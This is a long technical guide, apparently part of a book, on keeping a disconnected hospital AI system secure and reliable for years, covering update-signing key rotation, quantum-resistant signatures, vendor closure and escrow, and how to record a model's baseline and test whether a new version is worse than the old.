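### 2027: replacing root keys before they expire

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. Certificates expire, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but a site that doesn't receive the replacement certificate in time may be unable to update.

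Microsoft's 2011 certificates for Secure Boot, which many servers use to check the first software they load, began to expire in June 2026. Affected machines still start, but they can't receive some later fixes to their start-up software until someone adds the newer certificates. At a disconnected site, an engineer has to do this by hand. The hospital needs a list of every key and certificate in the system, with a reminder at least six months before each one expires so that two disks can arrive in time.

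The root file, the signed list from which the installer learns which keys to trust, also expires. The hospital has version 2, which lists five root keys, R1 to R5, and requires three signatures. The vendor wants to retire R2 because its holder is leaving. Under the rules of The Update Framework, the replacement works like this:

1. The new holder creates key R6 on an offline device.
2. The vendor writes root file version 3, which lists R1, R3, R4, R5 and R6 and has a later expiry date.
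3. At least three of the keys in version 2 sign the new file, and so do at least three of the keys in version 3. R1, R3 and R4 are in both lists, so their three signatures would be enough. If the vendor replaced all five keys at once, it would need six signatures.
4. The vendor publishes version 3 and keeps the earlier versions available.
5. The site checks that the new version number is exactly one higher than its own, checks both sets of signatures, and stores version 3.

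The signatures from the old list show the site that people it already trusts approved the change. Those from the new list show that enough of the new key holders can sign, so the vendor can't lock itself out with a list of unusable keys. R6 should also sign, though the rules don't require it here, to confirm that the new device works.

Foundries.io, which sells an update service for devices, provides separate commands to start a replacement, review it, sign it, and apply or cancel it, as listed in its manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates*. A vendor can therefore collect the signatures over several days without changing what customers receive.

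### 2028: a lost root key and a stolen one

The device that holds R4 breaks. The vendor still has four keys, so it repeats the procedure and issues version 4 with a replacement key. It would do the same if someone stole one or two root keys, since a thief needs three.

If three devices broke, the two remaining holders couldn't sign a new root file. Updates would continue until the current file expired, and then an engineer would have to take a new one to every site. Setting root files to expire after about a year makes this less likely, because the vendor has to use its root keys every year and will discover a broken device while the others still work.

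Theft of three keys is much worse. The Update Framework's specification advises assuming that the attackers have installed malware and taken over machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. The vendor has to deliver new root keys by a separate route, such as a site visit.

The hospital would be better off than a connected site, because the thief would also have had to get a disk into the building. Its engineers could use a different computer to compare every release installed since the theft with the vendor's records. If they couldn't account for a release, they should erase the server and reinstall it from older media.

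### 2029 to 2031: two years in storage

The hospital rebuilds the ward and stores the server for two years. When the server comes back, it still has version 4 of the root file, but the vendor has reached version 7.

The installer can't go straight from version 4 to version 7. Version 7 is signed with keys listed in versions 6 and 7, and the vendor has replaced most of the keys listed in version 4. If only R1 remains from version 4, the installer can check one signature but needs three. It can check version 5, which was signed with three keys from version 4. It can then use the keys in version 5 to check version 6, and those in version 6 to check version 7.

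Versions 5 and 6 have expired, but the installer accepts them as intermediate steps and checks the expiry date only on the last file. Otherwise no site could resume updates after a long gap. The vendor has to keep every root file it has issued, which is easy because each takes up only a few kilobytes.

The site still trusts keys that the vendor retired while the server was in storage, so someone who found three of them could sign a false version 5. The vendor therefore has to destroy retired root keys or guard them as carefully as current ones. After updating, an engineer should phone the vendor to check that both have the same hash for version 7.

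The clock is also a problem because its battery has run down and it reads January 2020. Expired files therefore look current, and an attacker could supply an outdated release that passes the expiry check. A clock set too far ahead makes every genuine file look expired. If each manifest includes its signing date, the installer can store the latest date and refuse to run when the clock shows an earlier time. This sets a lower limit on the time but can't show how much time has passed since that date. Two people should set the clock from an independent source and record that they did so. A satellite receiver is convenient, but someone nearby can fake its signal.

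The engineers bring the server back in this order:

1. They correct the clock. The installer records the time once, at the start, so that a file valid at 11:55 p.m. doesn't expire halfway through a long copy.
2. They apply root files 5, 6 and 7.
3. They install the newest release and skip the ones in between. They need its full weights, not a difference file.
4. They run the full re-evaluation, since two years of changes have arrived together.

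### 2031: signatures that a quantum computer can't forge

While the server was in storage, the vendor also began to change its type of signature, because a large quantum computer could break the old type. Nobody has built one yet. Anyone who can factor the larger number in an RSA public key can calculate the private key. In the small key from the first section, that number is 33, which is 3 times 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20. The private key is 7, because 7 times the public key's other number, 3, is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. No existing computer can factor the far longer number in a real key, but a large quantum computer could. It would also break Ed25519 and ECDSA, the other two signature types that the 2024 text of The Update Framework documents.

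Encryption is already at risk, because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Signatures don't have that problem, because a forgery made in 2035 can't alter an update that the hospital installed in 2028, so it may seem safe to wait.

The first owner of such a computer could forge root files as well as releases. A vendor still using RSA couldn't then send its customers new keys, because their installers couldn't tell its root file from the attacker's, so someone would have to visit every site. The same applies to an installation that is in storage during the change, because its chain of root files begins with RSA signatures. Start-up code is even harder to change, as many chips have a built-in key that nobody can replace. The hospital should have asked in 2026 whether the server could check quantum-resistant signatures when it starts.

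ML-DSA, which the US agency NIST standardised in 2024, relies on a hard problem about grids of points in many dimensions. The vendor can use an ML-DSA key much like an RSA key. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions.

In the simplest hash-based signature, the vendor prepares to sign a single binary digit by picking two secret numbers and publishing their hashes. It reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1, and anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. Signing a file's 256-digit hash takes 256 such pairs. If the vendor signs a second file with the same pairs, it reveals both secrets at about half the positions, and a forger can choose either digit there, so each set of secrets is safe for only one signature. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version and join many one-time keys under a single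 public key by pairing hashes as in the transparency log.

| Scheme, in a common setting | Signature size | Signatures per key | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | 384 bytes | No practical limit | A large quantum computer could forge it |
| LMS | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 | The signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| XMSS | 2,500 bytes | 1,024 | The same |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | No practical limit | Like an RSA key |
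| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | No practical limit | Signing is slow |

With LMS and XMSS, the signing device must record which one-time keys it has used. Restoring it from an old backup would make it reuse some of them. NIST's rules for these schemes forbid copying the private key out of the device, so the key is lost if the device breaks. The vendor therefore needs several devices, each with its own key.

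Forty releases over ten years would use a small part of an LMS key that can produce 1,024 signatures. Signing a timestamp every day for the same period would take about 3,650 signatures, so it would require a larger key or a different scheme.

Any of these signatures is tiny next to 140 GB of weights, but they can be too large for an old installer. The Update Framework limits the size of root files, and the software's developers choose the limit, which may be only tens of kilobytes. Six signatures in the most secure of the compact SLH-DSA settings total 179 KB, so an installer with that limit would reject a root file containing them.

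For the hospital's vendor, ML-DSA seems the best choice for frequent signatures. SLH-DSA suits the root keys because they sign only about once a year, so slow signing doesn't matter, and nobody has to keep count of signatures. Using both also protects against a mathematical discovery that breaks ML-DSA.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets the main American deadlines for quantum-resistant cryptography. Federal agencies must move their high-value and high-impact systems to quantum-resistant methods by the end of 2030 for establishing encryption keys and by the end of 2031 for signatures. The earlier government-wide target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). The order also calls for a proposed rule by 19 December 2026. The rule would require contractors to follow the federal standards by the end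 of 2030, so a vendor might have to change its signatures a year before its government customers do.

National security systems have a separate schedule. In 2022 the NSA called for their software and firmware to carry only quantum-resistant signatures by 2030. An EU roadmap targets the end of 2030 for high-risk uses, and British guidance targets 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Neither the roadmap nor the guidance directly binds a hospital, but all of these dates fall within the life of its server.

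Replacing RSA signatures takes three releases. The first, which the vendor signs with RSA, lets the installer check the new signatures. The second adds a root file with the new keys, and the third removes the RSA keys. The vendor has to keep the first release available for sites that were offline, because their old installers can't read any later release.

### 2033: a discontinued model and a server that is too small

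The vendor stops maintaining the hospital's model. Its replacement has 400 billion parameters and takes up 200 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, but the server's chips have 160 GB of memory.

The old weights keep working after support ends, provided the licence has no end date. A licence file that needs yearly renewal could shut the system down, so the hospital should have ruled out such a file in the contract. If the vendor operates the equipment, the customer may lose the model altogether.

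Software support for the chips can also end in stages. Nvidia launched its V100 chip in 2017. In August 2025 it dropped the chip from version 13 of CUDA, the software AI programs use to run on its hardware. The last compatible driver branch will still receive fixes until August 2028. A site with V100 chips can therefore still get driver fixes when new inference engines no longer run on them.

The hospital could keep the old weights and ask for security fixes to the engine and driver. It could also take a smaller model from the same vendor or compress the new model further, and either would need a full re-evaluation. New chips would cost more but might extend the system's life beyond 2036.

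The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lets a vendor fix flaws in only the latest version of its software if customers with older versions can get the latest one free of charge and don't have to pay extra to adapt their hardware or software. A vendor couldn't rely on this rule if the new version needed more memory than the customer's server had. The rule concerns security flaws, so it wouldn't oblige the vendor to correct poor summaries.

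### 2034: the vendor is sold and later closes

A company that buys the vendor may write to customers that it will use new keys, but an attacker could send the same letter. If the sale included the old root keys, the new owner can sign the next root file with them, and the hospital's installer can check it as usual. If the old owners destroyed those keys too early, someone has to visit every disconnected site.

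A year later the new owner closes the business. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closes. The relevant article doesn't require it to hand over source code or weights.

Escrow can fill this gap. The vendor deposits the material needed to maintain the product with a neutral company, which releases it to customers if the vendor fails or ends support. For an AI system, the deposit should include:

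- the source code of the installer and of any changes to the engine, with the exact build tools
- the weights at full precision and the scripts that compressed them
- prompts, filters, training settings for adapters, and test suites
- a list of every outside component and its licence.

Customers can discover that a deposit is incomplete only when they need it. An independent engineer should build a release from the deposit once a year and compare its hash with that of the release the vendor shipped. The vendor may also have built its product on another company's model, which the vendor has no right to deposit. Open weights avoid that problem, but the deposit must still include the vendor's own adapter and prompts.

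The new maintainer needs a way to sign updates. The vendor can provide one by keeping in escrow a root file that names the maintainer's keys and already has the old key holders' signatures. This is better than putting the root keys themselves in escrow, where a thief could find them all in one place. Since the site accepts only the next version number, the vendor has to replace the escrowed file whenever it issues a new root file. If the server isn't locked to the vendor's keys, the hospital can instead install its own root file by hand.

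### 2036: choosing what to do at the end of support

The server still works, but nobody is obliged to repair it. The hospital has four options.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the system and keep using it | A replacement is coming and doctors check every summary | Spare parts run out, and incoming letters can still contain text that misleads the model |
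| Replace it | The hospital still needs the function and can pay for it | The new system may make different mistakes |
| Take over maintenance | The escrow deposit works and several sites share the cost | Few engineers know the code |
| Switch it off | Staff can do the work without it | They may have lost practice |

Isolating the server adds less protection at this hospital than at a connected site, because the server never had a network link to the vendor. The remaining routes in are disks, staff computers and the letters. An engineer can block unused ports and ban all media except approved disks, but cannot block the letters, because the model has to read them to be useful.

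Taking over maintenance is expensive for a single customer. If it needs two engineers at a total of €200,000 a year, one hospital would probably do better to replace the system, while a group of 20 hospitals sharing the cost would pay €10,000 each. A company that supplied the group with a substantially modified version would take on the manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for the part it changed.

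The hospital should probably order a replacement about two years before support ends and isolate the old system if the new one arrives late. It should set an end date for the isolation period, since known flaws will accumulate unfixed. If the replacement still isn't ready by then, the hospital can reasonably switch off a summariser, because doctors can write the letters themselves. A factory that can't run its production line without the AI has to order earlier.

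## Recording the old version's behaviour and setting acceptance limits

A site can compare a new version with the old one only if it has a record of how the old one behaved. A hospital that replaces its server may soon have no machine that runs the old weights, and a customer of vendor-operated equipment can lose a model on the day the vendor withdraws it. The site therefore has to record this baseline before an update arrives, while the current version still works. It also has to decide beforehand how much worse a new version can be and still be accepted, because people who have already seen the results tend to find reasons to accept them.

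A hypothetical triage assistant in a hospital's emergency department reads the notes a nurse makes when a patient arrives, proposes an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), and gives a reason. For a level 1 patient, it also calls a paging tool to alert the doctors on duty. The nurse makes the final decision.

### Choosing the test cases

Most test cases should come from the site's own work, because the vendor's tests don't contain the site's patients, forms or abbreviations. A random sample of last year's arrivals shows how the assistant handles ordinary work, but it will probably miss rare emergencies. If a condition affects one arrival in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including it, so clinicians have to add such cases deliberately.

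Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks into six groups: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. The framework recommends a compact frozen suite of core tasks and earlier failures, which the site reruns whenever the model, the prompts or much of the document collection changes. For the triage assistant, such a suite might contain 400 cases:

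| Group | Cases | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arrivals | 200 | A sprained ankle | The level two clinicians agreed on |
| Rare emergencies | 60 | A heart attack without chest pain | Level 1 or 2 |
| Past failures | 40 | The assistant read "denies chest pain" as chest pain | The corrected level |
| Required refusals | 30 | A nurse asks it to prescribe a drug | It declines and refers the nurse to a doctor |
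| Legitimate requests that sound alarming | 10 | How much paracetamol is fatal? | A useful answer |
| Tool calls | 20 | A level 1 patient arrives at night | One page, to the night team |
| Paired notes | 40 | The same broken wrist in patients of different ethnic backgrounds | The same level for both |

Zhou also suggests planting invented names and record numbers in the documents and then trying to make the system reveal them. This tests for leaks without putting a real patient's data at risk.

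The way the hospital picks its cases can bias the comparison. The new version can't score higher than the old one on cases chosen because the old version got them right, or lower on cases chosen because the old version got them wrong. The hospital should therefore choose the ordinary arrivals without looking at the assistant's answers, and report results for each group of cases separately. Two clinicians should independently write down the expected level for each case, also without seeing those answers. If they can't agree on a case, it needs a range of acceptable levels.

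### What to store with each answer

The record should let an engineer rerun a case years later, or rescore an old answer without rerunning it. For each case the hospital keeps:

- the complete text that reached the model, including any retrieved documents
- what each tool returned, so that a later change in a hospital database can't alter the test
- the full reply, any tool calls, and the reason the engine stopped writing
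- the score, and the version of the rule or model, or the name of the person, that gave it
- the site configuration, including the type of chip, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the things that can change the arithmetic.

The reason a reply stopped matters because engines cut replies off at a maximum length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems with different length limits. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model scored 51.55%, and the engine cut off 59.2% of the replies. With 512 tokens, it scored 92.04%, and the engine cut off 3.0%.

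A new version that writes longer explanations than the old one could fail only because a length limit cuts off its replies. If the emergency department uses the same limit, nurses would see cut-off replies too, but the remedy would be to change the limit and test again.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that turns off randomness in word choice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

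The differences begin with rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits of every number can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An engine handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it may split up its long sums differently depending on the batch's size. When two words are nearly tied, the resulting rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

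A model's reply to the same request can change depending on which other requests are processed in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical model computes identical results from an identical batch, so the variation does not come from processor cores finishing in a random order, as is commonly believed. A hospital that tests its assistant on an idle machine, one request at a time, may therefore see no variation, even though nurses see it on a busy evening.

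The lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. In a speed test, the engine took 42 seconds instead of 26, which is 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode in the engine SGLang. If the hospital turns on such a mode only for tests, it is testing a different configuration from the one its nurses use. Even with such a mode on, replies can change when an update brings new hardware or software.

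Greater numerical precision also makes results more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these setups with a common 16-bit format, and almost none with 32 bits. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few different answers change the score a lot. Storing weights at 32 bits would double a 140 GB model to 280 GB, which many sites couldn't run.

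Most sites will have to measure the variation instead. The hospital runs its suite five times on the incumbent version, under a normal load and at the temperature it uses every day. Suppose 365 cases come out right every time, 20 come out wrong every time, and 15 come out right in four runs out of five. The average score is 94.25%. If the hospital compared one run with another, it would find two or three cases that had gone from right to wrong, even though nothing had changed. If it had installed an update between the two runs, these cases would look like negative flips, which are cases that the incumbent handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The next section covers how many cases and runs a reliable comparison needs.

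An unstable answer to a rare emergency is a problem whether or not an update is planned. If the old version misses a heart attack in one run out of five, the hospital should deal with that now instead of waiting for an update.

### Scoring by rule, by people and by another model

An exact rule suits answers with a fixed form, such as an urgency level or the team that the assistant pages. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it first has to find the answer in the reply. Verma applied three rules to the same stored replies. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%, and looking for a number after a special marker gave 87.87%. The third rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "the answer is", sometimes picked up a number from the middle of a calculation and gave 54.59%.

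If the assistant writes "Level 2, reassess in 15 minutes", a rule that takes the last number as the triage level returns 15 instead of 2. The hospital can avoid this by making the assistant put the level in a separate field.

A scoring rule that worked for the old model can also fail on a new one. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Verma scored one Qwen model at 77.2% when it wrote out its answer. The same model scored 21.1% when the method used the probability of each answer letter at the start of the reply, because the letter didn't reliably come first. The two methods differed by 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. When an update changes the model family, someone should read a sample of replies alongside their scores.

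People can judge things that can't be checked by rule, such as whether the assistant's reason makes sense, but they are slow and they disagree with each other. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) asked two people to accept or reject 60 replies from a marketing assistant. They agreed on 83.3% of the replies, but because both accepted most replies, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.36.

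A second model can judge each reply against written criteria. Maiorano's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict as one person on 80.0% of the replies and as the other on 73.3%. The two people agreed with each other about as often. However, the assistant also ran on a Gemini model, and a judge may be too lenient on mistakes made by models from its own family.

The judge also rejected nine of the 40 replies that the study's automatic checks had passed, for faults such as inventing product features or using the wrong language. It accepted 13 of the 20 that the checks had failed. Those 13 had come too late or by the wrong route through the software, which a judge can't see in the text. Rules should be used to check the triage assistant's levels, pages and response times, and people or a judge should check the reasons it gives. Clinicians should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

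Judges vary from run to run as well. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) names model judges and regression suites among the tools that wrongly assume repeatable output. They also change when their own developer updates or withdraws them. Suppose the hospital's judge accepted 90 of the incumbent's 100 stored explanations. The hospital then has to replace the judge, and the new one accepts 84 of the new version's explanations. The assistant seems to have become worse, so the engineer has both judges score both sets:

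| Explanations accepted out of 100 | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent version | 90 | 83 |
| New version | 91 | 84 |

Each judge gives the new version a slightly higher score than the old one. The apparent loss of six points came from comparing scores by different judges. The engineer could discover this only because the hospital had kept the old version's full replies.

The same doubt can arise with real results. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) used an automated measure of how closely answers to finance questions kept to the retrieved documents. In one setting, GPT-4.1 scored 0.665 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.387. Maiorano suspects that GPT-5.2 paraphrases more and that the measure penalises paraphrase. Nobody reviewed the answers by hand, so either the model or the measure could be at fault.

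### Fixing the limits in advance

The hospital needs both an absolute and a relative limit. An absolute limit is a score that every version must reach. If the only limit were an absolute one of 85%, an update that lowered the score from 94% to 86% would pass. A relative limit compares the new version with the one it would replace and sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss the site will accept. With only a relative limit, small losses can accumulate, and twenty updates that each lose one point would lower the score by twenty points.

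The acceptance limits also need a list of failures that block a release regardless of the other scores, because one missed heart attack among 400 cases lowers the average score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

| Measure | Incumbent, average of five runs | Limit for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arrivals at the right level | 92% | At least 88%, and at most 2 points below the incumbent |
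| Ordinary arrivals rated too urgent | 5% | At most 8% |
| Rare emergencies at level 1 or 2 | 60 of 60 | **One miss in any run blocks the release** |
| Past failures now handled correctly | 35 of 40 | At least 35 |
| Required refusals | 30 of 30 | **One breach in any run blocks the release** |
| Legitimate requests answered | 9 of 10 | At least 9 |
| Correct tool calls | 20 of 20 | At least 19; **a level 1 patient without a page blocks the release** |
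| Paired notes given different levels | 1 of 20 pairs | At most 1, after a clinician has reviewed it |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | 6 seconds | At most 10 seconds |

These figures are only an illustration. Clinicians have to set the real ones, since they know the consequences of each kind of error. The limit on ratings that are too urgent rules out a version that puts every patient at level 1, which would catch every emergency but be useless for triage.

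The hospital should confirm that the old version meets the acceptance limits. If it doesn't, the limits could block an update that performs better than the old version. The hospital should also decide who may make exceptions to the limits, and require that person to give the reason in writing.

### Three published approaches to release decisions

Zhou argues that a site needs rules linking each test result to an action, such as blocking a release or ordering a review, because good tests may otherwise have no effect. Zhou's January 2026 framework doesn't prescribe thresholds. It draws on experience with an assistant for clinical research software but includes no measurements, and nobody has yet compared its results across organisations. Zhou also suggests that minor prompt changes might need only part of the test suite, but Grok's prompt failures in 2025 are a reason to be careful about which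 changes count as minor.

Maiorano's two papers, both from March 2026, do report measurements. In the self-testing study, an automatic gate checked a marketing assistant 38 times in four weeks, over more than 20 internal releases. It had five limits:

- at least 80% of tasks completed
- at least 90% of research conversations with their context intact
- 95% of replies within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
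- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them.

The gate promoted builds that met every limit, held builds for human review if a result narrowly missed its limit, and rejected builds if a result fell below 70% of its limit. It promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. Both rejected builds had completed every task but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, so a gate without the citation limit would have promoted them.

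Two rejections are weak evidence, especially because both came in the first two runs and for the same reason. The study counts these builds as severe failures because they broke the citation limit, but it does not separately measure the harm they would have done.

The other limits were loose. Between runs 26 and 27, which both used 106 tests, task completion fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, but the gate still promoted the build because the limit was 80%. A relative limit would have flagged the drop, and an engineer would then have needed repeated runs to tell whether it was more than ordinary variation. A safety limit of 95% lets one test in twenty fail, which would be far too many for triage. Maiorano proposes at least 99% for healthcare.

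The gate's logic also needs testing. The paper's sample code treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time, so it would reject any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds. Testing the gate on a few made-up sets of results, each with a known correct decision, would expose such a mistake.

The readiness harness combines several measures into one weighted score, with different weights for sites where cost, risk or speed matters most. It also has policy rules that no score can override. To test the harness, Maiorano damaged the prompts of a GPT-4.1 system that sorted support tickets. One version lost its main safety instructions, and another was biased in how it sorted tickets. The harness rejected both versions on both collections of tickets.

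On the customer-support tickets, removing the safety instructions raised sorting accuracy from 28.3% to 35.0%, while the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to zero. A site that measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The test used 60 tickets, so the gain in accuracy amounted to four tickets. In the mildest case, the gate rejected a prompt whose policy score had fallen by two points, or about one ticket. A limit that tight could also reject an unchanged system because of chance variation between runs.

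The harness study also shows why a site shouldn't compare a new version only with the version it replaces. A simple word-counting program sorted 88% of the IT tickets correctly, while the best GPT-4.1 run sorted 43%. A site that checked only that each update was no worse than the last could have missed for years that a much simpler tool did the job better.

### Replacing test cases that have aged

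A frozen test suite gradually stops representing the work the system does. New treatment rules can make an expected answer wrong, and the suite may not cover new kinds of patient. Some tests also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between versions. In Maiorano's self-testing study, for example, the measure of whether conversations kept their context stayed at 100% in all 38 runs.

Adding cases makes the scores harder to compare. As the marketing assistant's suite grew from 59 to 133 cases, task completion showed a significant downward trend. Maiorano thinks the tests became harder, but says that only an experiment with a fixed set of cases could isolate the effect.

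The hospital can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed core and adding a separate block of new cases each year. It runs the current version on the new block before the next update, so both versions have a score on every case. If a treatment rule changes, clinicians correct the expected answer and the engineer rescores the stored replies. The hospital removes a case only for a written reason, and never because the new version failed it.

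### Keeping cases out of training

A suite also loses its value if its cases get into a model's training data, because the model can then learn the answers without getting better at triage. For example, the hospital might report a missed heart attack, and the vendor, trying to fix the error, might add that note to its training data. The next version could then pass that case but miss a similar one.

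When a test case exposes a fault, it is safer for the hospital to send the vendor a newly written case that shows the same fault and keep the original in the suite. If the vendor needs the original, the hospital should move it to a separate group and stop counting it as independent evidence. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a prompt until the suite passes also make the suite less independent, even if nobody retrains the model. The hospital should therefore keep perhaps a quarter of its cases sealed until the final test.

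Rewritten cases can reveal leakage. If the assistant handles the original notes much better than reworded versions with the same medical facts, it may have seen the originals.

### Testing without exchanging confidential data

The hospital can't normally send patients' notes to the vendor, and the vendor may not want to hand over its jailbreak tests. The simplest solution is for the hospital to run its own tests on site and send the vendor only the totals for each group. The vendor can supply its tests as a signed package that runs on the same machine, though the hospital's administrators could probably read them. If neither side will accept that, an independent tester can work with both sets on site under a confidentiality agreement. On vendor-operated equipment, even a sealed test case passes through the vendor's system, so the contract has to forbid the vendor from keeping it or training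 on it.

When the vendor needs examples, clinicians can write fictional patient cases. Software can produce more, but the results need checking. Maiorano's harness study compared support tickets generated from fixed templates with tickets written by a language model. Only 7% of the summaries in the template tickets were unique, compared with 40% in the model's tickets, although the samples differed in size. The template tickets matched the planned mix of ticket types exactly, while the model's tickets deviated from it once. Maiorano warns that a model may reproduce text it has memorised, and treats synthetic cases as a supplement to real ones.

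A rare illness and a date can identify a patient even after names are removed from the records. Hashing patient numbers, as the harness does with ticket numbers, gives weak protection if the numbers are short. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in under a minute to find a match. The hospital should give each case a random label, and the list that links labels to patients should stay on site.

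A hash works well for a whole file. Before the update arrives, the hospital can put the sealed cases, expected answers and limits into one file, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and send the vendor the file's hash. If the vendor later suspects that the hospital changed the test to reject its update, an auditor can hash the file on site and compare the result with the hash the vendor received.

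## Testing whether the new version is worse than the old

Once the hospital has recorded its baseline and fixed its limits, it can compare a new version of the triage assistant with the incumbent. The frozen suite has only 200 ordinary arrivals, too few to measure a small change, so the hospital runs both versions on 2,000 arrivals from the past year. The incumbent gets the urgency level right for 1,840 patients and the new version for 1,860. Accuracy has risen from 92% to 93%, but the two versions don't make the same mistakes:

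| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 1,780 | 60 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 80 | 80 |

The 60 patients in the top right cell are negative flips, and the 80 in the bottom left cell are positive flips. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two numbers. An update with 20 positive flips and no negative ones would also have raised accuracy by one point, and would have been much easier to accept.

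The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, here 60 out of 2,000, or 3.0%. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the incumbent got right, which gives 60 out of 1,840, or 3.3%. The two rates are far apart when the incumbent is often wrong, so a vendor who quotes a flip rate should say which denominator it used.

A clinician should read all 60 cases, because the flip rate gives every change the same weight. Moving a sprained ankle from level 4 to level 5 does little harm, but moving a heart attack from level 1 to level 3 could kill someone. The 80 cases that both versions got wrong are also worth reading, because the errors may differ. If the old version always rated migraines too urgent, the nurses have probably learned to correct for it, and they won't expect a new version to rate them too low.

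### Flips in published updates

Researchers have found negative flips in almost every update they have examined. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further for the same task twice, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, average accuracy was 86.03% both times, but 4.17% of all cases went from right to wrong. On a test with pairs of questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points and produced negative flips in 2.82% of cases, about eight times the gain.

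In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same in larger models. For each task, they trained one adapter for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 1 and another for the Llama 2 of the same size. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how an everyday scene continues, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the cases flipped from right to wrong and about 10.4% from wrong to right.

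Flips from right to wrong were most common when accuracy barely changed. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 more than doubled accuracy on HellaSwag, and only 2.47% of cases flipped to wrong, partly because Phi 1 had answered few correctly to begin with. Still, a vendor's description of an update as minor is not evidence that few answers got worse.

Flips are harder to count in summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues scored each summary from Llama 1 and Llama 2 by the words it shared with one written by a person. The average score rose from 32.06 for Llama 1 to 32.28 for Llama 2, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Many of those drops must be trivial, since one different word can lower the score. A hospital that compares discharge summaries this way should decide beforehand how large a drop counts as a flip.

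More recent models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used the second kind of rate, so these figures are shares of the cases that the older model got right:

| Update | Hard multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
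|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of these 15 comparisons and fell by 0.6 points in the other, Llama on MMLU-Pro. The multiple-choice flip rates may overstate the problem, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and some of the older model's right answers were probably lucky guesses. Flip rates for the same update also vary so much between tasks that the hospital can learn little about triage from the rate on a public benchmark.

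### Trying to predict which answers will flip

If an engineer could tell from the models' internal numbers which answers had flipped, clinicians would need to check only those. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and measures of how much the two models' probabilities differed. They scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that had stayed right. A signal no better than guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

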